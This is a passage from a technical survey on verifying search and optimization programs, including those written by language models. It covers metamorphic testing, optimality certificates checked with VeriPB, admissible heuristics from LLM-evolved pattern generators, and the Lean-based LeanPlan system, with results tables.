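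The table shows the percentage of test states in which each method found a fault, for six of the nine problem types. A fault here is a suboptimal plan or a failure to solve a solvable state.

| Problem type | Changing one feature | Shared cost record | Conventional search | Record and search combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
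| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| Floortile | 1.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Conventional search found more faults than either method that relied on relations alone. The main advantage of the shared record was that it usually found its first faults sooner. Even the combined method can miss many faults. In Blocksworld, it found faults in 34.7% of the states, while all the methods together found them in 69.2%.

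*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) tested the transition relation more directly by trying every sequence of up to two actions from a state and then letting the policy continue. If any of these routes had a lower cost than the policy's own plan, that plan was suboptimal. This check exposed suboptimal plans in 49.0% of the Blocksworld states that the policy solved, compared with 20.1% for Aras, a program that tries to shorten a given plan. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the figures were 15.2% for the check and 90.1% for Aras. The check may have found fewer in Gripper because the policy repeats the same mistake wherever it starts, so its plan costs are all too high but consistent with each other.

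Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, tested four neural networks that control a simulated household robot. They replaced an action halfway through a route, sent the robot towards another object first, narrowed its field of view, or changed the lighting and materials. None of these changes should make the shortest route shorter, but the robot finished in fewer steps in 31.9% of tests on average. In one example, it took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when it had an extra intermediate goal.

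Such a result proves that a shorter route existed, but it does not always show that the robot made a bad decision. The robot has to explore a home it doesn't know, and a detour can lead it to the target by luck. This explanation does not apply to a search program that knows the whole instance.

### Tests of optimization models written by language models

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested the output of language models. Those models translated word problems into variables, constraints and an objective for an existing solver, rather than writing search programs themselves. As with the OR-Tools programs discussed earlier, the main risk is a mistranslation.

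Each number in a word problem has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and the role determines how the optimum should respond when the number changes. Li and Hai derived a set of tests from this:

- Raising a capacity cannot make the optimum worse, and raising a requirement cannot make it better.
- Making an activity extremely expensive should give the same result as forbidding it, provided the problem can be solved without it.
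- If costs come only from meeting requirements, setting all requirements to zero should give a cost of zero.
- Swapping all the data of two interchangeable items should leave the optimum unchanged.
- Setting a capacity to zero should make the problem unsolvable, if the correct formulation has no solution in that case.

A correct translation provably passes all the new tests, as long as the roles are right. An earlier method had no such guarantee. It changed a capacity drastically and reported an error if the optimum moved by less than 5%, but a correct model's optimum may not move at all if the model has spare capacity. On 326 correct models, the earlier method raised a false alarm for 54.9%, and the new tests raised none.

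To measure how many errors the tests find, Li and Hai made 6,947 faulty models, each with one deliberate error. They ran the tests once with access to the structure of the correct formulation and once with only the roles and the faulty model, as a user would have to. The table shows the share of faulty models detected for some of the errors.

| Error | Correct structure known | Only roles known |
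|---|---|---|
| Minimizing instead of maximizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Missing part of the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective multiplied by 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Added constraint that never matters | 0% | 0% |

The two rows of zeros at the bottom match what Li and Hai proved cannot be detected. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number is undetectable but harmless, because the same solutions stay optimal. A constraint that makes no difference on any tested instance is also undetectable, but it can matter on other instances.

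They also proved that no test that changes only one number can detect that the model multiplies that number by a constant. Suppose a buyer needs one item, which costs 2 from supplier A and 3 from supplier B, and the model multiplies A's price by 10. It compares 20 with 3 and reports an optimum of 3. The model passes a check that raising either price never lowers the reported cost. But if the developer swaps the two prices, the model compares 30 with 2 and reports 2. The true optimum is 2 both times, so the change from 3 to 2 exposes the error. Swapping works only if the problem has two interchangeable elements, like these suppliers.

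Most worryingly, the tests detected none of the missing constraints without the correct structure, because a model that omits a constraint still behaves consistently with its own, easier problem. Language models do make this mistake, as they did in their OR-Tools programs.

By changing the numbers in the problem, the tests found some errors that a comparison with the optimal cost would miss. Of 5,545 faulty models with errors that the tests can in principle detect, 1,321 happened to give the right optimum for the original numbers. When the correct structure was available, the tests detected 40.4% of these 1,321 models.

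When language models wrote the translations, they also had to identify the roles, which caused new false alarms. For one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B produced 562 models with the right optimum, and the tests flagged 155 of them. A review of all 155, first by a language model and then partly by people, found that 76.8% of the alarms came from misidentified roles and 23.2% from real defects in the flagged models. A stricter rule for when to apply a test reduced the 155 alarms to 13, but the tests then missed more faulty models.

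A strong language model asked to review the translation found more errors than the tests did. Given 132 faulty models and 60 correct ones, DeepSeek-V4-flash identified 93.2% of the faulty models by majority vote over five answers, compared with 47.7% for the tests. It also rejected 11.7% of the correct models, while the tests rejected none. A developer could reasonably use both, treating a failed test as proof of an error in the model or its roles and the reviewer's objections as possible errors to check.

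### Why confirming a suspected mistake is hard

A failed relation proves that a plan is suboptimal. A developer may also suspect that a plan is suboptimal even though it has passed every check. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that deciding whether it is can be as hard as optimal planning.

If the program's plan costs 12, finding a plan of cost 11 would confirm the suspicion that it is suboptimal. A lower bound of 8 leaves the question open, because the optimum could be anywhere from 8 to 12. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that lower bounds do not help to confirm a mistake even when the developer combines them with upper bounds and compares two states. Whenever such a comparison succeeds, the upper bound for the suspected state is already below the cost of the program's plan, so the developer still has to find a better plan. A lower bound can only help to show that the plan is optimal.

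Asking about only one action does not make the problem easier. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *Is This a Good Decision?*, proved that deciding whether a given action begins an optimal plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in the same class of very hard problems as deciding whether a plan exists at all. Their proof turns the question of whether a problem P has a plan into a question about one action:

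1. Add a new start state with two actions.
2. Let the first action lead to the original start of P at no cost.
3. Let the second lead straight to a goal, at a cost higher than that of any plan for P that never repeats a state.

The free action is optimal exactly when P has a plan. A method that could always quickly judge whether a single action is optimal could therefore quickly decide whether any planning problem is solvable.

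Checking actions one at a time can also mislead if some of them cost nothing. Steinmetz and colleagues give an example with two states, each with an action to the goal and a free action to the other state. If only reaching the goal matters, the free action can begin an optimal plan from either state. But a policy that always chooses the free action moves between the two states forever. The proof about the transition relation avoids this problem because it requires a real plan from every state.

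Many individual cases are still manageable. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues modified A* to track which routes begin with the suspected action and to prefer them in a tie. The search can stop early if all the open states, or none of them, are on routes that begin with that action. With one heuristic, it settled 106 cases in under a tenth of a second each, while ordinary A* needed at least a minute or did not finish.

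With its best heuristic, the method determined whether the action was optimal in 1,648 (52%) of 3,178 test cases from planning competitions, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per case. The other 48% remained undecided.

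## Certificates and proofs of optimality

To prove that a plan is optimal, one must show that no other plan for the instance has a lower cost. A long search that fails to find a lower-cost plan does not prove this.

An optimality certificate proves that a plan is optimal for one instance, and a separate program can check the proof. Two other methods ensure that the heuristic is admissible, because a correct A* program with an admissible heuristic always returns optimal plans. One restricts the language model to choices that can never cause an overestimate. The other lets the model write any heuristic but requires it to prove that the heuristic is admissible for a whole family of instances.

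### Certificates for a single plan

*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) describes planners that produce a machine-readable proof along with each plan. The first approach adds a cost limit just below the cost of the plan and proves that no plan can meet it. This can take far longer than finding the plan. In one example, n lights each have their own switch and all of them must be on. A* with the LM-cut heuristic finds an optimal plan after expanding n states, but the proof requires expanding 2ⁿ − 1 − n states, which is more than a million for 20 lights.

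Their second approach derives a lower bound for a state from the bounds for its successors. Suppose a state has two successors. Reaching the first costs 6, and any plan from there costs at least 2. Reaching the second costs 4, and any plan from there costs at least 5. Any plan from the original state then costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. In the experiments, a checker accepted all the certificates, and Mugdan and colleagues concluded that checking optimality adds noticeable overhead but is feasible.

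Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, designed a certificate that should work with more kinds of planner. Its main part is an invariant, which is a condition on a state and the cost of reaching it. The condition must hold for every combination of state and cost that can occur, and it may also hold for some that cannot. To prove that no plan costs less than B, the certificate includes proofs of three statements, or lemmas:

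- Initial state: the invariant holds for the start state at a cost of 0.
- Action step: if the invariant holds and an action is applied without the cost reaching B, it still holds afterwards.
- Goal: the invariant does not hold for any goal state at a cost below B.

For the coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and a target of 6, the optimal payment is 3+3, so B is 2. Write x for the amount left and c for the number of coins handed over. A suitable invariant is

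x + 4c ≥ 6.

At the start, x is 6 and c is 0, so x + 4c ≥ 6. Each coin lowers x by at most 4 and raises 4c by exactly 4, so x + 4c never falls. At the goal, x is 0, so 4c ≥ 6, and every payment must therefore use at least two coins.

The invariant also allows some impossible combinations, such as 4 left after one coin. This is harmless because extra combinations cannot rule out a real plan as long as all three lemmas hold.

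The greedy program's payment for the same target, 4+1+1, has no certificate of optimality. To certify a bound of 3, the invariant would have to hold at the start, after one coin worth 3, and after two such coins. After the second coin, the amount left is 0 and the cost is only 2, which contradicts the goal lemma.

A certificate can also support a lower bound on plan cost when nobody has found a plan that matches it, so others can use the bound without trusting the solver.

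### What the checker does

The certificate expresses everything as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. Each fact about a state has a variable, and several more variables hold the cost as a binary number. A goal of three facts becomes g₁ + g₂ + g₃ ≥ 3. The action-step lemma uses a second copy of the variables to describe the state after the action.

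The proof can derive new inequalities from existing ones by a few fixed rules, such as adding two together or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. In the coin example, dividing 4c ≥ 6 by 4 and rounding up gives c ≥ 2.

A plan validator first confirms that the plan is legal and calculates its cost. The optimality verifier then checks that the inequalities describe the original problem, and VeriPB, an existing proof checker, verifies the three proofs. The optimality verifier does not assume that the search program or its heuristic is correct.

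This makes a certificate a stronger test than plan validation. If a successor function omits the coin worth 3, a validator still accepts the plan 4+1+1. But the action-step lemma covers every action in the original problem, including handing over a 3, so a certificate based on the incomplete search would fail.

### Writing a certificate during an A* search

An A* program can record most of the certificate as it runs. The certificate's invariant covers each expanded state, paired with the cost at which the search expanded it or any higher cost. For each state still open at the end, the heuristic must supply a separate proof that no plan through that state costs less than B.

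In Graph 1 from the discussion of coding errors, two actions of cost 1 lead from S through A to G, and one action of cost 3 leads directly from S to G. With a heuristic of 0, A* expands S at cost 0 and A at cost 1, then selects G at cost 2. The invariant therefore holds for S at cost 0 or more, A at cost 1 or more, and G at cost 2 or more. Every action from one of these state-cost pairs leads to another, and none of the pairs has G at a cost below 2.

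Now suppose the heuristic wrongly gives 5 for A. The program returns the direct plan of cost 3 while A is still open with a cost so far of 1. To complete the certificate, the heuristic would have to supply a proof that no route through A reaches the goal for less than 3. The route through A costs 2, so no valid proof exists, and the checker will reject any attempt.

A plan can be optimal even if its certificate is rejected, because the program may have found the plan by luck or the code that writes the proof may contain a bug. An accepted certificate proves optimality even if the program has errors that did not affect this instance.

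Dold and colleagues worked out the heuristic's part of the proof for two common types of heuristic. One, the pattern database, stores the exact costs of a simplified version of the problem. A developer who wants certificates for a heuristic written by a language model would need a way to generate proofs for that heuristic too.

*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) confirms the theory with Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs by computer. It shows that if a certificate for B is valid, every plan costs at least B, and that a suitable finished A* run yields a valid certificate. Language models wrote much of this formalization. According to its entry page, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the first part under Traytel's guidance, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the rest with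 little interaction.

### How much certificates cost

Dold and colleagues argue mathematically that for A* with either of their two types of heuristic, writing the certificate multiplies the running time by at most a constant factor. They give no measurements of the overhead, so that factor could be 1.2 or 10. Traytel's formalization doesn't determine the factor either, because it leaves out the length of the proofs.

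The closest measurements come from other kinds of optimization that also use VeriPB. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tested a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. Writing proofs added 19% to the median solving time, but for 10% of instances the solver took more than 4.61 times as long. Of the 701 instances it could solve without writing proofs, six exceeded the limits when it wrote them. The researchers considered the time needed to check the proofs impractical, although they had not tried to reduce it.

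Koops, Le Berre and colleagues report better results in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* for two solvers that work directly with pseudo-Boolean constraints. Writing and checking proofs for these solvers performs almost as well as in SAT solving, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. Certificates are routine in SAT solving, and Helmert and Schindler (2026) note in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* that the SAT Competition has required them since 2013 for formulas that a solver reports as impossible to satisfy.

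Helmert and Schindler also show how to translate a planning problem with a cost limit into a problem about the safety of a hardware circuit. This makes planning certificates a special case of circuit certificates, so planning researchers may be able to reuse tools from circuit research.

None of these results shows how long certificates take for a typical planning problem. Even if they are slow, they could be useful for checking the reference costs in a test suite, since a developer has to check each cost only once. But a program in daily use needs a certificate for every new instance.

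### Heuristics that are admissible by construction

In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose how to simplify a problem, while an ordinary planner calculated the heuristic values. The model writes a Python program, called a pattern generator, that takes an instance and returns several patterns, each a list of facts to keep. For each pattern, the planner ignores all other facts, solves the simplified problem and uses its optimal cost as an estimate for the real one.

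The estimate can never be too high. Removing facts only removes requirements, so any plan that works in the real problem also works in the simplified one at the same cost. The optimal cost of the simplified problem is therefore at most the real optimal cost.

In the earlier example of the robot next to a locked exit, the optimal plan is to fetch the key from another room, return and leave, for a cost of 3. If the pattern keeps the robot's location but not the key, the robot can leave immediately, so the estimate is 1. If it keeps both, the estimate is 3. A pattern that keeps only the key has no goal left to reach, so its estimate is 0. A bad choice of facts for the pattern slows the search but does not make its plans suboptimal. By contrast, the search program that left the key out of its actual states returned a plan of cost 6.

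Using several patterns gives better estimates, but adding their values can count an action twice. Suppose two simplified problems each need three actions of cost 1, and one action helps in both. The real problem may need only five actions, but the estimates add up to 6. The planner avoids this with saturated cost partitioning. It takes the patterns in some order, assigns each one only the part of every action's cost required to preserve its estimates, and leaves the rest for later patterns. In this example, the shared action counts in the first problem but is free in the second, so the total is at most 5.

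Phung and colleagues improved the generators with an evolutionary method. Kimi K2.5 wrote new versions of earlier programs, and the system scored each version by how many states the planner expanded and how long it searched on training instances. The method ran for 100 iterations in each of seven domains, or families of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions. A generator could return at most 20 patterns, and each simplified problem could have at most five million states.

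They tested the best generator for each domain on 30 new instances and compared it with five other ways to choose patterns. It solved at least as many instances as the best alternative in four of the seven domains, and more than any other method in two of those. It also evaluated each state substantially faster than the strongest alternatives. In the other three domains, at least one alternative solved more, so having a language model choose the patterns is not always an improvement.

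The guarantee depends on the planner's human-written code, which could still contain bugs. The language model cannot undermine the guarantee by choosing the wrong facts. A certificate for each plan would also guard against bugs in the planner. Dold and colleagues expect that their certificates can be extended to cost partitioning, but they have not yet done this.

The method also limits what the model can express. A person who knows about lifts might write a formula that counts the passengers still waiting and the floors the lift must visit. A pattern generator cannot return such a formula because it can only return a choice of facts.

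### LeanPlan: one proof for a whole domain

LeanPlan lets the model write that kind of formula. Its heuristics, proofs and search program are all written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each proof, however the model found it. The proof is about the same code that the planner runs, so nobody has to translate a proved formula into a program and risk making a mistake.

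The system of Pereira and colleagues works as follows.

1. A fixed program translates the domain's PDDL actions into Lean.
2. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiments, receives this translation, the training instances and a library of existing proofs. It writes a heuristic, a proof, and checks for any assumptions that the proof makes about an instance.
3. The agent builds the code, runs the planner on the training instances and uses the errors and results to revise its work.
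4. When the agent stops, a separate program rebuilds everything. It rejects any attempt to add new axioms or to use Lean commands that skip a proof, and confirms that the assumptions hold for all the training instances.

The proof must show that the heuristic is 0 at every reachable goal state and that no action lowers its value by more than that action's cost. These two properties make the heuristic admissible.

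A heuristic that always returns 0 would pass this test but would not help the search. The system therefore also compares the planner with Scorpion, a leading human-written optimal planner. With the new heuristic, the planner must solve at least as many training instances as Scorpion and expand fewer states in total on the instances both solve.

The checks in step 2 are necessary because a PDDL file can describe an impossible situation, such as the same passenger waiting on two floors. A heuristic that counts both floors could then overestimate the cost, so LeanPlan rejects any instance that fails the checks. The checks also found a mistake in the training data from the 2023 International Planning Competition. One instance of the floor-painting puzzle listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move onto the same tile. The organisers have since corrected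 the file.

### The lift heuristic

In the Miconic domain, a lift takes passengers to their destinations. Moving to any other floor, letting one passenger board and letting one passenger leave each cost 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristic is

h = 2W + R + F.

W is the number of passengers waiting, and R is the number in the lift. F is the number of different floors where someone is waiting or needs to get off, excluding the lift's current floor. Besides the lift's movements, each waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while each passenger in the lift only needs to leave, which is one action.

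Suppose the lift is on floor 1 and a single passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3.

| State | W | R | Floors still needed | h | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift on 1, passenger waiting on 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 4 | Move to 2 |
| Lift on 2, passenger waiting | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Board |
| Lift on 2, passenger in the lift | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Move to 3 |
| Lift on 3, passenger in the lift | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | Leave |
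| Passenger on 3 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

The heuristic gives the exact remaining cost at every step of this plan, but it can be too low in states outside the plan. If the lift goes straight from floor 1 to floor 3, the passenger is still waiting and only floor 2 counts as needed, so h is 3. The real remaining cost is 4, because the lift has to return to floor 3 after fetching the passenger.

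To show that h never falls by more than 1, the proof considers each type of action:

- A move reaches at most one needed floor, so F falls by at most 1. The number of passengers waiting and riding does not change.
- Boarding turns a waiting passenger into a riding one, which lowers 2W + R by 1. It does not lower F, since F already excludes the current floor and the passenger's destination still counts.
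- Leaving lowers R by 1. The destination is the current floor, so F does not change.

At the goal, nobody is waiting or riding and no floor is needed, so h is 0 for any number of floors and passengers.

The full Lean proof must establish more than this arithmetic, for instance that the code counts each needed floor once and that the PDDL actions change the counts as described.

### What LeanPlan solved

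Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on ten domains from the 2023 competition and three new ones that had never been public, so solutions to those three could not have been in the model's public training data. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with an accepted proof for each of the 13 domains. On average, the agent tried 10.3 versions of the heuristic, worked for about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 per domain.

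The agent ran only once per domain, so the experiment does not show how reliably it would succeed in repeated runs. Success on all 13 domains is also compatible with a fairly high failure rate on other domains. With no failures in 13 domains, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 21%, and even that assumes the domains are a random sample.

Each planner had 300 seconds and 8 GB of memory per instance. The table shows how many of the 90 instances in each domain it solved. Scorpion's recommended settings use saturated cost partitioning, which Phung and colleagues also used.

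| Domain | LeanPlan | Scorpion, recommended settings | Scorpion with LM-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 72 | 30 | 30 |
| Blocksworld | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Miconic | 37 | 40 | 36 |
| Transport | 14 | 17 | 9 |
| All 10 competition domains (900 instances) | 281 | 221 | 198 |
| Qubit Routing | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Cisterns | 25 | 26 | 10 |
| All 3 new domains (270 instances) | 67 | 51 | 11 |
| Total (1,170 instances) | 348 | 272 | 209 |

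LeanPlan solved 76 more instances than Scorpion with its recommended settings. Much of the difference comes from Spanner, a domain where a worker walks along a one-way path, picks up single-use spanners, and then tightens nuts at a gate. If the worker passes too many spanners without taking them, the worker can no longer tighten every nut. LeanPlan's heuristic detects this by comparing the number of loose nuts with the number of usable spanners the worker carries or can still reach, so the search can discard the state at once. Excluding Spanner, LeanPlan still solved 209 instances in the competition domains, against Scorpion's 191.

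Scorpion did better in four of the competition domains, including the lift domain in the example above. LeanPlan's main strength was on large instances. Among the 595 competition instances with more objects than any training instance of their domain, it solved 53 and Scorpion 13. Optimal planning remains hard, and LeanPlan solved only 30% of all the instances.

The proofs do not slow down the search, because the planner never runs them. To compare the search programs themselves, Pereira and colleagues also ran both planners with a heuristic that gives no guidance. On competition instances that both could solve, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's. A better heuristic can easily make up for this difference.

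LeanPlan refused three instances because they failed the checks for the proof's assumptions, and it counted them as unsolved. All three were in Cisterns, where the planner must move water between tanks to reach given levels. Scorpion solved one of them, which explains its lead of one in that domain. A refusal is inconvenient, but the user knows about it, whereas a planner that uses a heuristic outside its assumptions might return a suboptimal plan without warning.

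The test results agree with the proofs. The plan validator VAL accepted every plan, and whenever several planners solved the same instance, their plans had the same cost.

### What remains unproved

LeanPlan also proves that any plan its A* program returns is legal, and that the plan is optimal if the heuristic is admissible and 0 at the goals. This rules out the search errors described earlier, such as stopping too early or failing to reopen a state. However, the proof starts from the planning problem as represented in Lean, so it does not rule out errors made before that point.

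If the PDDL description does not match the task the user had in mind, the proof is valid but applies to a different problem. *RPX* (2026), a system that certifies changes that AI agents make to optimization models, has the same limitation. It proves how two mathematical models are related, but someone still has to check separately that the original model matches the ordinary-language description.

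The program that reads PDDL files has no proof either. If it misread an action, every later step would work on the wrong problem. There could also be mistakes in the Lean definitions of what PDDL means, in Lean's kernel and compiler, or in the software that runs the compiled code. Many people use the kernel and compiler, so a serious error there is less likely to go unnoticed than one in a new parser.

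LeanPlan cannot prove that an instance has no plan. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so they use 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to represent infinity, and the search discards any state with a value that high. In principle, such a state could still have a plan that costs more than a trillion, so if LeanPlan runs out of states, it reports only that it found no plan. For the same reason, the proof of optimality covers only plans that cost less than 2⁴⁰, which is no restriction in practice.

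A more important restriction is that LeanPlan currently requires every action to cost 1, so it could not handle the five SearchBench puzzles with unequal costs, such as the taxed coins. It also supports only a basic part of PDDL. Pereira and colleagues leave other costs and richer descriptions to future work, and they have tried only one language model.

### Statistical bounds on learned heuristics

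Some heuristics are trained neural networks, and it is hard to prove anything about every value a large network can return. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained heuristics with a method that penalises overestimates directly. They tested it on pattern databases for the 3×3×3 Rubik's Cube, where a learned heuristic can replace a large table of stored costs. The heuristic overestimated the cost for fewer than one state in a million, and it performed as well as or better than standard ways to compress such tables.

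Even at a rate of one in a million, a table with 100 million entries could have up to 100 that are too high, and each entry stands for many positions of the full cube. A* can return a suboptimal plan only if overestimated states lie on the optimal plans, so the effect of these errors depends on where they are. If they were spread at random and an instance had a single optimal plan with 20 states, the chance that the plan contained an overestimated state would be about 1 in 50,000. Errors in a trained network may be concentrated in certain kinds of positions, so the risk could be much higher for instances whose optimal plans pass through those positions.

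Futuhi and Sturtevant also derived bounds on how many training examples a heuristic needs before its results carry over to new instances. For neural networks, the number depends mainly on the network's depth and width, not on how many states the problem has. Another result bounds the expected extra cost of a plan using the largest overestimate on an optimal path.

These bounds let users estimate the risk of a suboptimal plan, which may be enough for a puzzle or a delivery route. They describe average behaviour on instances drawn in the same way as the training data, but LeanPlan's proof applies to every instance that passes its checks, including any chosen because they are unusual.
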